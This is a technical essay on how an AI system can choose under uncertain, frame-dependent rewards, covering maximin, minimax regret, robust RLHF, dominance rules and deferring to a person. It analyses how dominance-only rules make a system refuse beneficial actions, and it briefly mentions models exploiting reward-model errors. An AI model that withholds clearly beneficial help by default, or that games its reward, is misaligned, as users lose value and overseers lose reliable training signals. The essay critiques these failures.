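$$\text{Minimax regret:}\quad \min_a \max_{r \in R}\Big[\max_b r(b) - r(a)\Big]$$

$$\text{Weighting:}\quad \max_a \sum_{r \in R} p_r\, r(a)$$

Maximin selects the option whose lowest reward is highest, which is B. Regret is the gap between an option's reward and that of the best available option under the same reward function. A has a regret of 0 if frame 1 is right and 3 if frame 2 is right, while B has a regret of 6 or 0, so minimax regret selects A. Weighting requires a probability for each reward function, and it favours A whenever frame 1 has a weight above one-third, including when the weights are equal.

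The assistant can reduce its largest expected regret from 3 to 2 by choosing at random. If it picks A with probability *p* and B otherwise, its expected regret is 6(1 − *p*) under frame 1 and 3*p* under frame 2. The larger of these is smallest at *p* = 2/3, where both equal 2. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves a similar result for a choice between two treatments. If one treatment is better throughout the range of possible effects, the minimax-regret policy is to choose it every time, and otherwise it is to randomise. The guarantee holds only on average, so a user who gets B when frame 1 is right still loses 6.

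Minimax regret also depends on which other options are available. Adding an option D with rewards of 0 and 9 raises the best reward under frame 2 from 5 to 9, so the largest regret becomes 7 for A, 6 for B and 10 for D. B now has the smallest maximum regret, so the assistant chooses it, even though the rewards for A and B haven't changed. Under maximin or fixed weights, adding an option can't reverse the ranking of two others.

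### The common-scale problem

Now multiply every frame 1 reward by 0.1. The ranking within that frame stays the same, but the rules change their choices:

| Option | Frame 1 × 0.1 | Frame 2 | Lowest reward | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| S | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.65 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.6 |

Maximin now picks A, while minimax regret and equal weighting pick B. Dominance is unchanged because it compares two options only under the same frame. The other rules compare numbers across the two frames, which makes sense only if both frames measure reward on a common scale.

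Minimax regret and weighting need that scale to have a common unit, so that a gain of 1 means the same under both frames. Maximin also needs the levels to be comparable. Subtracting 7 from every original frame 1 reward leaves all the regrets unchanged, but A now gets 3 and B gets −3 under that frame, so maximin switches to A. The Bradley-Terry model determines only differences in reward, so training could return either version. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that adding a constant during training leaves regret unchanged, while methods that maximise reward may need an anchor, such as an "I don't know" answer with a fixed reward.

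Choices don't supply the common unit. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues point out that someone may choose apples over oranges and bananas over grapes without revealing which preference is stronger. The Bradley-Terry model gets a unit from how often judges reverse their own choices. Under frame 1, the original gap of 6 between A and B predicts that judges pick A 99.8% of the time, and the smaller gap of 0.6 predicts 65%. But a lower rate may mean that frame 1's wording makes people care less about the difference, or just that it confuses them. If they are only confused, the smaller gap isn't evidence that less is at stake.

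Economists face the same problem as the assistant when they compare utility between people instead of frames. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Kenneth Arrow held that such comparisons have no meaning, though most theorists have since moved beyond the early negative readings of his impossibility theorem. The problem also arises for an agent unsure which moral theory is right. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) notes that if one theory measures value in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", a weighted sum gives the second undue influence, and that it is unclear how to put theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology on one scale.

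Developers could rescale the rewards in each frame so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1. In the original example, A then scores 1 in frame 1 and 0.25 in frame 2, while B scores 0.25 and 1, so they tie under maximin, minimax regret and equal weighting. But the tie depends on C, which no sensible rule would choose. If C is removed, all three rules pick B. If C stays but its original reward in frame 2 falls from 1 to 0, all three pick A.

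Rescaling rewards is also a value judgment, and it is easy to miss in training code. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) warns that when rewards differ in scale or variance across contexts, simple normalisation can silently give some parts of the data more influence than others. A developer who standardises the rewards from each frame has decided that a typical difference in reward matters equally in both frames.

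### Checking only the ends of a range

The admissible set may contain infinitely many rewards, but developers don't always have to check them all. In the earlier example, an answer's reward was *w* times its helpfulness plus (1 − *w*) times its caution, and the agreed comparisons left *w* between 1/4 and 3/4. As with the anchoring weights, one answer's lead over another is linear in *w*, so a lead that is positive at both ends of this range is positive throughout. An answer with helpfulness 6 and caution 3 leads an answer with helpfulness 2 and caution 4 by 5*w* − 1. This lead is 0.25 when *w* is 1/4 and 2.75 when *w* is 3/4, so the first answer dominates. It would not dominate if *w* could fall below 1/5, where the second answer has the higher reward.

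The ends of the range of *w* are also enough for the rules based on an option's lowest reward or largest regret. An option's reward changes linearly with *w*, so it is lowest at an end. Its regret is the maximum of several linear functions, one for each alternative, which always peaks at an end. For weighting, developers need only the average of *w*.

When several weights are unknown, finding an option's worst case means checking the corners of the set of possible weights. Ten weights, each with its own range, produce 1,024 corners, so it is easier to use a linear programme to find the worst reward for a given option. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends this to policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. For a fixed policy, finding the worst reward means minimising a linear function, which can be done efficiently if linear constraints define the set of possible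 rewards, as agreed comparisons do here. The policy with the best worst case may have to choose actions at random, and the best policy for one starting point may not be best for another.

Checking only the extreme weights can fail if the reward isn't linear in the weight. For example, if the system doesn't know how long an answer the user wants, a reply that contains both a short and a long version may beat a medium answer at both extremes but lose to it in between. Checking the extremes can also fail if the system learns the weight before acting. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train one language model that reads the user's weights in its prompt, such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful". The model's behaviour changes with the weights, so the weights on which it performs worst need not be extreme. Training on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness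 but failed for humour and helpfulness, where extreme weights worked better. They therefore keep shifting the training weights towards those on which the current model performs worst.

Even this simple formula has a common-scale problem. Suppose answer X has helpfulness 9 and caution 1, and answer Y has 2 and 6. X leads by 12*w* − 5, which is −2 at the lower end and 4 at the upper end. The maximum regret is 2 for X and 4 for Y, so minimax regret picks X. If we instead divide reward by *w* to measure it in points of helpfulness, the leads become −8 and 5.3, and the rule picks Y. Both versions rank every pair of answers the same way at every weight, so comparing answers cannot tell us which version to use.

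### Lazzati and Metelli's method

Lazzati and Metelli begin by asking what the learned reward is for. They describe each use by the outputs a system could give and a loss *L*(*r*, *x*), the cost of output *x* if *r* is the true reward. When the output is a policy, the loss is regret. When it is an estimate of how much someone prefers one policy to another, the loss is the size of the error. The robust output, and the loss it can't rule out, are

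$$x^* \in \arg\min_x \max_{r \in R} L(r, x), \qquad I = \min_x \max_{r \in R} L(r, x)$$

*I* is called the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use. In the writing example it is 2, because the assistant may randomise. If *I* is too large, developers need more feedback, stronger assumptions or a lower standard. Most reward-learning methods instead return any reward that fits the data and treat it as correct. In the example, the assistant would then choose A or B depending on which frame's reward it happened to receive, and could lose 3 or 6.

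This measure is less strict than the framework of Skalse and colleagues, which, as Lazzati and Metelli describe it, accepts feedback for a use only if every remaining reward leads to the same output. Suppose one reward gives three actions 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them 0.9, 1 and 0. The best actions differ, so the feedback fails that test, although always taking the first action loses at most 0.1. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that mixing the first two actions equally would be even better. This appears to be a slip, because an equal mixture loses 0.5 under the first reward. Their formula gives a mixture that takes the first action about 91% of the time, with a largest expected loss of 0.09.

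The safest reward to give an agent may also be one that doesn't fit the data. Suppose two rewards fit the data. One gives three actions values of 1, 0 and 0.5, and the other gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. An agent that maximises either reward will lose 1 if the other is right. Always taking the third action limits the loss to 0.5, but no weighted average of the two rewards makes that action the only best one. To ensure that the agent takes it, the developers would have to use a reward that ranks the third action first, even though they know that reward is wrong.

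How much the robust approach helps depends on what the reward is used for. If the loss behaves like a distance, the approach can at most halve the worst-case error, but if the loss is regret, there is no such limit. Suppose the feedback shows only that a certain policy is optimal. A reward that scores every policy equally fits this feedback, and an agent that maximises it might do anything. If the agent instead maximises a reward under which only that policy is optimal, it has zero regret.

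Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles one of these uses, estimating how much more a person values one policy than another. It takes as input comparisons of trajectories, comparisons of policies, and demonstrations that are at most a known amount below optimal.

1. From recorded runs, estimate how often each policy takes each action in each state. If there are demonstrations, also explore their environments to learn what each action leads to.
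2. Search the admissible set for the reward that makes the first policy's lead smallest, *m*, and the one that makes it largest, *M*.
3. Return the midpoint, (*M* + *m*)/2, as the estimate and half the width, (*M* − *m*)/2, as the uninformativeness.

The midpoint minimizes the worst-case error. Both searches in step 2 are convex problems, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal.

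With a probability the developers can set as high as they like, the estimate's error exceeds the uninformativeness by at most a tolerance ε, and the reported uninformativeness is within ε of its true value. The data and computing steps needed grow only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and time steps. The guarantee assumes that some reward satisfies every constraint by a margin ξ. The amount of data needed grows with 1/(ε²ξ²), so halving either ε or ξ quadruples it. If developers imposed conflicting choices from different frames as constraints, there might be no such reward, and the guarantee wouldn't apply.

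In the experiment, a driver on a three-lane road passes balls, squares and triangles over five steps. A simulated person, Alice, values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm estimates how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, using one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three of trajectories. It returns 0.2, the midpoint of the range mentioned earlier (−0.62 to 1.02), so its error can be at most 0.82. The true value is 0.39. An arbitrary reward from the set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. Lazzati and Metelli gave the algorithm the exact policies and environment, so the experiment illustrates the method but doesn't test how well it works with limited data.

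The range includes zero, so neither way of driving dominates. Choosing right could lose up to 0.62 and choosing left up to 1.02, so minimax regret picks right. In any choice between two policies, this rule picks the first exactly when Rob-ReL's midpoint is positive. Steering right with probability 0.62 would lower the largest expected loss to about 0.39, which matches the true value only by coincidence.

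These losses depend on a scale that Lazzati and Metelli chose. If a reward satisfies a list of comparisons, so does the same reward multiplied by 1,000. Without a limit on the size of the reward, the worst-case loss could be infinite. They require the reward for each step to lie between 0 and 1, which is a reasonable convention, but Alice's comparisons can't confirm it.

Low uninformativeness also holds only for the options considered. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) observes that a regret bound for one set of policies generally doesn't transfer to another, and that a small bound doesn't show that the system has learned the person's values. If all the available edits are nearly the same, regret will be small no matter how little the assistant knows, but it may be large once someone adds a new kind of edit.

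### Robust training for language models

Researchers have begun to build such rules into RLHF, mostly to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) gives a maximin objective for groups of people with different preferences, in which the policy maximises the lowest group's score after the usual penalty for drift. Developers could treat each frame as a group, but the frame with the lowest scores would then determine the training objective, even if the frames' scales were not comparable. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against the worst reward among those sufficiently correlated with a proxy, and reports better worst-case performance than an earlier method across several environments.

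Training against the worst-case reward can be too cautious. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare it with training against the worst-case regret. They let the true rewards for the answers to a prompt differ from the learned ones by a total of at most δ. For worst-case reward, the most damaging error subtracts the full δ from the reward for the model's most frequent answer, so the model learns to spread its answers evenly, even if the reward model ranks them correctly. For worst-case regret, the most damaging error adds δ to the reward for a high-scoring answer that the model rarely gives.

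If three answers have learned rewards of 3, 2.5 and 0, and δ is 2, the value rule gives each of the first two answers half the time. The regret rule, by Wang and colleagues' formula, gives the first 62.5% of the time and the second 37.5%. They prove that if the learned ranking is correct, the regret rule's true reward is at least as high as the value rule's.

They tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, against one reward model and scoring it with another. The table shows the highest improvement over the starting model:

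| Method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, full version | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a standard training algorithm | 1.27 |
| PPO, an older standard algorithm | 1.20 |
| Worst-case regret, simpler version | 1.17 |
| Ensemble average minus a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Staying close to familiar answers | 0.96 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

The full version spreads its bonus over several answers and allows for larger reward errors as the model drifts from its starting point. The simpler version did slightly worse than ordinary training, so these refinements matter as much as the choice of regret. The evaluator was a reward model that the researchers also used to tune their settings. The results support using regret rather than worst-case value, but a test with human judges would be more convincing.

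Other methods fall between averaging and maximin. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the cautious reward

$$\tilde r(a) = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r(a)/\beta}\big]$$

where the average is over possible rewards and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. For normally distributed rewards, this is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. A very large β gives the average, and a β near zero gives the worst case. With equal weights on the two frames in the writing example, B scores 4.4 and A 2.7 when β is 1, but A scores 5.2 and B 4.5 when β is 10. Allowing the model to drift further therefore makes it more cautious about the reward. Multiplying both frames' rewards by 10 without changing β has the same effect on the choice as dividing β by 10, so this rule needs a scale too.

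Some of this caution is needed only until more data is collected. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025), a system generates several answers and gives the one with the highest pessimistic reward estimate. The expected gap in reward between this answer and the best one shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. This method suits uncertainty from limited data, but not a conflict between frames.

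### Three meanings of "conservative"

People call a system conservative if it acts only on dominance, guards against the worst case (maximin), or stays near the status quo (S). With the rescaled rewards from the second table, these policies lead to three different choices. The first selects B, the only option that dominates S, the second selects A, and the third stays at S. A is worse than S under frame 2, and S is worse than B under both frames.

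Developers can combine worst-case caution with a preference for the status quo by measuring every reward as a gain over the status quo and then applying maximin. In the original example, A's gains are 7 and −1, B's are 1 and 2, and S's are 0. An option's lowest gain is positive only if the option beats S under every frame, whatever unit each frame uses. The rule therefore picks an option that dominates S if one exists, and otherwise stays with S. If several options dominate S, the choice among them still depends on the scale. As long as the true reward is in the set, the system never does worse than it would by doing nothing.

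The choice of dominance test can determine whether the system acts. Suppose a patient has an infection, and two antibiotics have rewards of (8, 5) and (5, 8) under two frames, compared with (1, 1) for no treatment. Neither drug dominates the other, so a system that requires one option to dominate all the others will leave the patient untreated. If it requires only an improvement on the status quo, it will give one of the drugs, since either is better than no treatment under both frames.

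Inaction can lead to a large loss even if no other action dominates it. Suppose treatment has a reward of 9 under one frame and 3 under the other, while no treatment has rewards of 1 and 4. Treatment isn't better under both frames, so a system following the dominance rule withholds it. If the frames share a scale, withholding treatment risks losing 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If they don't, we can't tell from these numbers which risk is greater, and calling inaction the safe choice assumes without justification that it carries the smaller one.

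In language model training, the penalty for drifting from the starting model also favours the status quo. Wang and colleagues note that such limits can suppress valuable improvements. The penalty also preserves the starting model's faults. If that model pads its answers, staying close to it keeps the padding, even when every admissible reward favours shorter answers.

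## When the ranking is too coarse to act on

If a system acts only on comparisons that hold under every frame, it will sometimes have no action it can justify. How often this happens depends on the number of options, the number of frames and how closely the frames agree.

### How many options remain

A useful benchmark is a set of *K* unrelated frames, each ranking the options in an independent random order. All *K* frames agree on a given pair with probability 2^(1−*K*), which is also the probability that a judge guessing at random passes an agreement filter.

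To count the undominated options under two frames, list all *n* options from best to worst under frame 1. Only an earlier option can dominate a later one, so the option in place *i* is undominated if frame 2 ranks it above everything earlier on the list. The chance of this is 1/*i*, and the expected number of undominated options is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. For three frames, the option in place *i* is undominated if no earlier option beats it under both of the other frames, and the two-frame count gives the chance of that. In general,

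$$E_K(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{E_{K-1}(i)}{i}, \qquad E_1(i) = 1$$

Fill and Sun (2024), in *On the Probability of a Pareto Record*, give an equivalent formula without the recursion:

$$E_K(n) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (-1)^{j-1}\binom{n}{j}\frac{1}{j^{K-1}}$$

The last column of the table covers the case where the status quo is one of the 10 options and is no better or worse on average than the rest.

| Frames | Chance of agreeing on a pair | Undominated among 10 | Undominated among 100 | Chance that one of 10 options dominates the status quo |
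|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 71% |
| 3 | 25% | 5.1 | 14.3 | 49% |
| 6 | 3% | 8.9 | 59.4 | 11% |

With six frames, a system choosing among 10 options could rule out only one on average and would find an improvement on the status quo about one time in nine.

Generating more options doesn't help much. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, prove that almost no options are dominated once the number of independent criteria (here, frames) passes about 2.9 times the natural logarithm of the number of options. With 100 options, the threshold is about 13 frames, where the expected number of dominated options is close to one. With 1,000 options, it rises to only about 20.

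Real frames usually have a lot in common, which tends to lower these figures. Fill and Sun prove that under positive dependence, in a sense they define, the expected number of undominated options can be anything from 1 up to the independent figure. Frames that tend to rank options in opposite orders leave more of them undominated, and if one frame exactly reverses another, every option is undominated. In the experiment on speech-like writing, the AI judge picked the same answer in both orders for 80% of pairs, compared with the half expected from independent frames.

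Data on people's choices are even more encouraging. In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin (2020) computed P* from two datasets. In one, 102 students chose among payment plans, and 53% made choices that produced a cycle in ordinary revealed preference. In the other, 1,193 single-person households bought groceries over ten years, and every household's choices produced a cycle. For people whose choices produced cycles, P* still left an average of only 1.32 options per menu in the experiment and 1.31 in the grocery data. The students' menus mostly had only two or three plans, but the grocery menus were larger. These results fit Bernheim's expectation that behaviour is coherent enough for the method to be useful. But neither dataset came from an attempt to vary the framing as widely as possible, so testing many frames will probably leave more options unranked.

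Where the gaps fall also matters. Bouacida and Martin give an example with options A, B1 and B2, in which two consumers can each be swayed either way between B1 and B2, so each consumer's ranking has exactly one gap. The first consumer prefers A to both, so P* recommends A and the gap is harmless. The second prefers both to A, so P* doesn't settle the choice between B1 and B2. A labelling project could therefore tolerate many order-sensitive picks between bad answers. Satisficing judges cause more trouble, because their picks depend on order when both answers are acceptable, and those are the answers it is most important to rank.

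### Small disagreements among many people

The ranking becomes much less useful when a decision affects several people. Economists call a division of goods Pareto optimal if no other division makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. Mandler (2014), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, applies this test to people whose preferences vary with the frame, and counts a person as better off only if no frame leads them to prefer the original division. He proves that small differences in preferences across frames can make every possible division Pareto optimal.

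Suppose Ann and Ben own apples and oranges. Without framing effects, Ann values an apple at 2.95 oranges and Ben values one at 3.05, however many of each they have. If Ann sells Ben apples for 3 oranges each, both gain, and they should continue until she runs out of apples or he runs out of oranges. Now suppose that framing can move each person's valuation by 0.1 in either direction, so Ann's ranges from 2.85 to 3.05 and Ben's from 2.95 to 3.15. Ann is sure to gain from selling an apple only if she gets at least 3.05 oranges, but Ben is sure to gain from buying it only if he pays at most 2.95. If Ben sells instead, he needs at least 3.15 and Ann would pay at most 2.85. So no trade is sure to benefit both, whatever they start with.

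People's valuations usually change as they acquire more of a good, so the result holds only near the current division. Suppose Ann's band is 2 to 4 oranges at that division and Ben's is 3 to 5. A price of 3.5 lies inside both bands, so no trade is a sure improvement for both people. If a few oranges move from one to the other, the bands shift slightly but still overlap, so the new division is Pareto optimal as well. The optimal divisions of two goods between two people therefore fill a region, rather than forming a curve as in the standard theory. A small distortion, such as pollution that slightly lowers the value of Ben's apples, also leaves the bands overlapping, so the old division is still optimal and the criterion gives no reason to respond.

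Mandler's theorem mainly requires that some price lie strictly inside everyone's band and that the bands change gradually as the division changes. A ranking can have gaps without meeting these conditions. An earlier version, Mandler (2008), explains that the value of one good in terms of another has to differ across frames. If it differs for only some of the goods, the set of optimal divisions grows less. His results don't depend on an unusually strict test of improvement, because he accepts a change if it is never worse for a person under any frame and is better under at least one. P* is stricter, so using it would leave at least as many divisions optimal.

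The same thing can happen with a setting that a language model applies to everyone, such as the length of its answers. Suppose one user's ideal length is 200 words under one frame and 300 under another, and answers get steadily worse as they move away from the ideal. Every length from 200 to 300 is then undominated. If a software fault lengthens the answers from 240 words to 260, the ranking doesn't place the new length below the old one. A jump to 350 would be detectable, because 350 is worse than 300 under both frames. But if the setting is shared with a second user whose ideal runs from 250 to 400 words, the undominated range grows to 200–400, and the jump to 350 is no longer detectable.

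This helps reconcile Mandler's pessimism with Bouacida and Martin's data. One person's choices may leave few options unranked, but a shared decision has to be supported by every person's choices. Suppose a change would benefit ten users, and for each user there is an independent 80% chance that their choices show the benefit in every frame. The chance that this holds for all ten is about 11%.

*The Trouble with Welfare Economics* (Mandler, 2025) describes a similar problem with public projects. Suppose 1,000 residents would each pay $5 for another acre of park but would each want $15 to give one up. Together they value an extra acre at $5,000 and the loss of one at $15,000, so if an acre costs $10,000, neither adding nor selling one is worthwhile. The current size counts as optimal, and so do many other sizes. Mandler says applied cost–benefit analysis avoids this by using only the smallest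 valuations. Using the $5,000 valuation here would favor selling the acre, which shows how the practice is biased against public goods.

### Mandler's later proposals

Mandler has since proposed two ways out. In *Welfare and Policymaking*, Mandler (2025) replaces the question of whether people are better off with an "availability test", which a policy passes if people can still afford what they bought before. They may not gain from such a policy, but he argues that nobody can legitimately object to it. A government could pass the test by giving people the right to repeat their old transactions, or by holding consumer prices steady while the prices that firms face change to encourage efficient production.

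A software company could imitate this by keeping a model's old behaviour available when it releases a new version. The guarantee is weaker if users follow defaults, because a user who would be better off with the old behaviour may never switch back. Passing the test also doesn't show that a change is worth making. The test doesn't apply where a system must give everyone the same answer, because the old answer is then no longer available.

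The other proposal brings back comparisons of utility between people, but only within one type of good at a time. Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, starts from people who can't settle how much one type of good matters relative to another. Suppose a planner has 12 meals and 12 doses of medicine for two people. Both people benefit equally from the same number of meals, and each extra meal helps less than the last. The same is true of medicine. Framing changes how heavily they weigh medicine against food. The planner should still give each person six meals and six doses, because this division produces the largest total benefit within each type, whatever the weights.

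Mandler proves that there is always a unique best division if the benefit from each type of good depends only on that type and each extra unit adds less than the last. *Economics without Preferences*, his 2025 book, develops the idea in its final chapter. The result depends on fixed supplies, because the weights would matter again if the planner could exchange meals for medicine. The method is therefore little help to an assistant deciding between an accurate answer and a clear one for a single user, since that decision depends entirely on the weights. The method also requires the planner to judge who benefits more from a meal, which Mandler regards as no easier or harder than when preferences are complete.

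### What staying put costs

Suppose the writing assistant from the earlier example can no longer offer the light edit, B, which was the only option that dominated the status quo. The heavy rewrite has rewards of 10 and 2 under the two frames, while leaving the draft alone has a reward of 3 under both. An assistant that acts only when an option dominates the status quo will leave the draft alone, giving up a possible gain of 7 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

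If the frames share a scale, leaving the draft alone is justified on average only if frame 1 has less than a one-in-eight chance of being right, since 7 × 1/8 equals 1 × 7/8. Without a common scale, the assistant would have to assume that a point under frame 2 is worth more than seven points under frame 1. Either might be true, but an assistant following the dominance rule leaves the draft alone without checking, and would do so even if the possible gain were 700.

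The rule also gives up this possible gain every time the situation arises. If the assistant handles 1,000 such drafts and frame 1 is right for half of the users, leaving every draft alone forgoes a net 3,000 points. A developer can estimate how much the rule gives up by recording, for each refusal to act, the largest gain and the largest loss that the frames allow. Many refusals like this one, where the possible gain exceeds the possible loss, would be a good reason to look for a sharper ranking, but refusals where the two are about equal would not.

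### Choosing arbitrarily, again and again

If staying put is too costly, the system could choose any undominated option, perhaps at random. This is reasonable for a single decision but can go wrong over several. Suppose a system holds option X and receives two offers in turn:

| Option | Frame 1 | Frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X, held at the start | 10 | 2 |
| Y, offered first | 4 | 5 |
| Z, offered to whoever holds Y | 9 | 1.5 |

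Y is worse than X under frame 1 but better under frame 2, so a system that has X may swap it for Y. Z is better than Y under frame 1 but worse under frame 2, so the system may then swap Y for Z, even though Z is worse than X under both frames. The loss can be large. If we write each option's scores under frames 1 and 2 as a pair, two permitted swaps could take the system from (10, 2) to (1, 2.5) and then to (1.5, 1).

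P* has no cycles, but this doesn't prevent the loss. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes someone with cyclic preferences who pays to go round in a circle, making each swap because they prefer the new option. Here the only P* comparison places X above Z, and neither swap relies on it. Bernheim and Rangel's result about chains doesn't apply either. It covers chains in which each option is no worse than the one before, in the sense of R', and Y doesn't meet that standard because the person would choose X over Y under frame 1. Being unranked is a weaker relation than being no worse, and a chain of swaps between unranked options can end at an option that P* ranks below the first.

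One repair is to keep the status quo unless something better comes along. In the *Introduction* to his book, Mandler recommends this and argues that it explains why people so often stick with what they have. If each swap is an improvement under P*, the final option can't be worse than the first, because that would complete a cycle. (Developers working only with pairs would have to check for cycles first.)

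Mandler adds that someone who follows this rule won't end up with an option worse than one they could have reached by trading differently. That is true only if refusing one offer doesn't remove a later one. Suppose that only someone who holds Y will next be offered W, which has rewards of 11 and 3. W is better than X under both frames, but a system that keeps the status quo refuses Y and so is never offered W.

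The alternative is to remember. The system may swap between unranked options, but it must refuse anything worse than an option it has already given up:

| Later offer, made only to holders of Y | Swap freely | Keep the status quo | Refuse anything worse than an option given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z (9, 1.5) | May end with Z | Ends with X | Ends with X or Y |
| W (11, 3) | May end with W | Ends with X | May end with W |

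The memory has to include offers the system turned down as well as options it held. Otherwise, a system holding (10, 2) could turn down (5, 6) and later accept (4, 5), which is worse under both frames than the offer it refused. If the frames' rankings are transitive, the rule always permits the current option, the new offer, or both.

These repairs rest on different assumptions about welfare. Keeping the status quo treats a missed improvement as more acceptable than an unjustified change. Remembering past options assumes they are still a fair standard, which may be false if the user's needs have changed. When needs are stable, remembering is the better rule because it gives similar protection without blocking routes like the one to W. However, it doesn't determine which unranked option to take, so the system could swap back and forth between X and Y without gaining anything. Adding even a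 small penalty for each swap would prevent this.

Developers face the same danger when they update a model. If they compare each release only with the previous one and approve it unless it is worse under every frame, the third release can be worse than the first under every frame. Testing each candidate against every earlier version, including rejected ones, would prevent this.

Keeping the status quo can also look irrational. If a system keeps whichever of X or Y it starts with, an observer might conclude that its preferences depend on the default. *Choices without preferences* uses an analysis of rational choice with incomplete preferences to explain several apparent anomalies in human behaviour, including attachment to the status quo and the effect of sunk costs. This fits McKenzie and colleagues' point that following a frame need not be an error when a person's values leave the options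 unranked.

### Making the ranking sharper

Developers can also try to fill the gaps. The simplest way is to drop a frame, a form of pruning that can add comparisons but never remove them. In the benchmark with random rankings, going from three frames to two cuts the expected number of undominated options among 10 from 5.1 to 2.9. But the comparisons gained depend on which frame is dropped. In the earlier case, frame 1 ranks three answers *a*, *b*, *c*, frame 2 ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*, and frame 3 ranks them *c*, *a*, *b*, so the three frames together rank nothing. Dropping frame 1 ranks only *c* over *a*, dropping frame 2 ranks only *a* over *b*, and dropping frame 3 ranks only *b* over *c*.

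| Frame dropped | Comparison gained | Answer ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *c* above *a* | *a* |
| 2 | *a* above *b* | *b* |
| 3 | *b* above *c* | *c* |

Someone could get rid of an unwanted answer by choosing which frame to discard. Dropping a frame assumes that the picks made under it don't indicate what is good for the person. Developers should justify that assumption without relying on the result, for example with evidence that judges misread the question, and should ideally decide which frames to drop before they see the rankings.

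Weighting the frames ranks every pair of options except exact ties, but it needs a common scale of utility, which choices don't supply. Apesteguia and Ballester's method, which Bouacida and Martin describe, avoids utilities by looking for the complete ranking closest to the observed choices. When people choose between pairs, this is the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices. The method assumes that the more often people choose an option, the better it is likely to be for them.

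In the three-answer case, each frame's own ranking contradicts four of the nine picks, so the method produces a three-way tie. Adding a new wording that gives the same ranking as frame 1 breaks the tie, because the ranking *a*, *b*, *c* still contradicts four picks while the other two now contradict six each. Bernheim and Rangel object to counting frames because a trivial variation on one frame can decide the result in this way.

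Developers can still get a cycle if they rank one answer above another whenever a large majority of frames agree, say at least two-thirds. In this case, two of the three frames place *a* above *b*, two place *b* above *c*, and two place *c* above *a*, even though no single frame contains a cycle.

To find a majority large enough to exclude cycles, suppose a share *q* of the frames must support each comparison, and consider a cycle of *k* options. At most a share 1 − *q* of the frames opposes any one link, so at most *k*(1 − *q*) oppose at least one. If this is less than 1, some frame supports every link, which is impossible because each frame ranks the options in order. The longest possible cycle among *m* options includes all of them, so the rule is safe if

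$$q > \frac{m-1}{m}$$

A share of exactly (*m* − 1)/*m* is not enough to rule out a cycle. If there are *m* frames, and each starts the same circular order one place later than the last, then each option in the circle ranks above the next in all but one frame.

To exclude cycles among 10 options, a majority rule must require more than 90% of frames to agree. With 10 frames or fewer, that means all of them. In general, such a rule can ignore a dissenting frame only if there are more frames than options, so most projects would gain nothing from it.

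A project with enough frames could rank many more pairs by allowing one frame to dissent. Suppose there are 11 frames and 10 options, and each frame independently has a 90% chance of placing the better option in a pair first. All 11 frames do so 31% of the time, but at least 10 do so 70% of the time. The rule assumes that a lone dissent is an accident, which is plausible if the frames are minor rewordings. But if the dissenting frame is the only one that explains the risks of a treatment, the rule discards the best evidence available.

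Developers could also accept a smaller majority and then remove the comparisons that create cycles. Bouacida and Martin test one such method, Nishimura's transitive core, on ordinary revealed preferences. It keeps *x* above *y* only if everything that beats *x* also beats *y*, and *x* beats everything that *y* beats. In the grocery data, where many menus were missing, P* had cycles for some households, but the transitive core never did. It was also coarser, leaving inconsistent households with an average of 1.60 options per menu, compared with 1.31 for P*. The transitive core of the two-thirds majority among the three answers drops all three comparisons, so the answers are unranked again.

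## Asking the person, and letting them decline to compare

A system whose ranking leaves options unordered can ask the person it is acting for, instead of guessing or doing nothing. The standard model of this decision is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first analysed. In this game, a person and a system both try to maximise the person's utility, but only the person knows what that utility is. The system can carry out a new option, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either approves the option or keeps the status quo.

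Suppose the new option is equally likely to be 4 points better than the status quo or 2 points worse. Acting gains 1 point on average, and doing nothing gains 0. Deferring to the person gains 2 if they always recognise the better option, because they approve the new one only when it is better. If they err 20% of the time, deferring still gains 1.4, and it beats acting as long as they err less than a third of the time. But a system that treats its best estimate, a gain of 1, as certain will calculate that deferring to the same person gains only 0.8, so it will act without asking.

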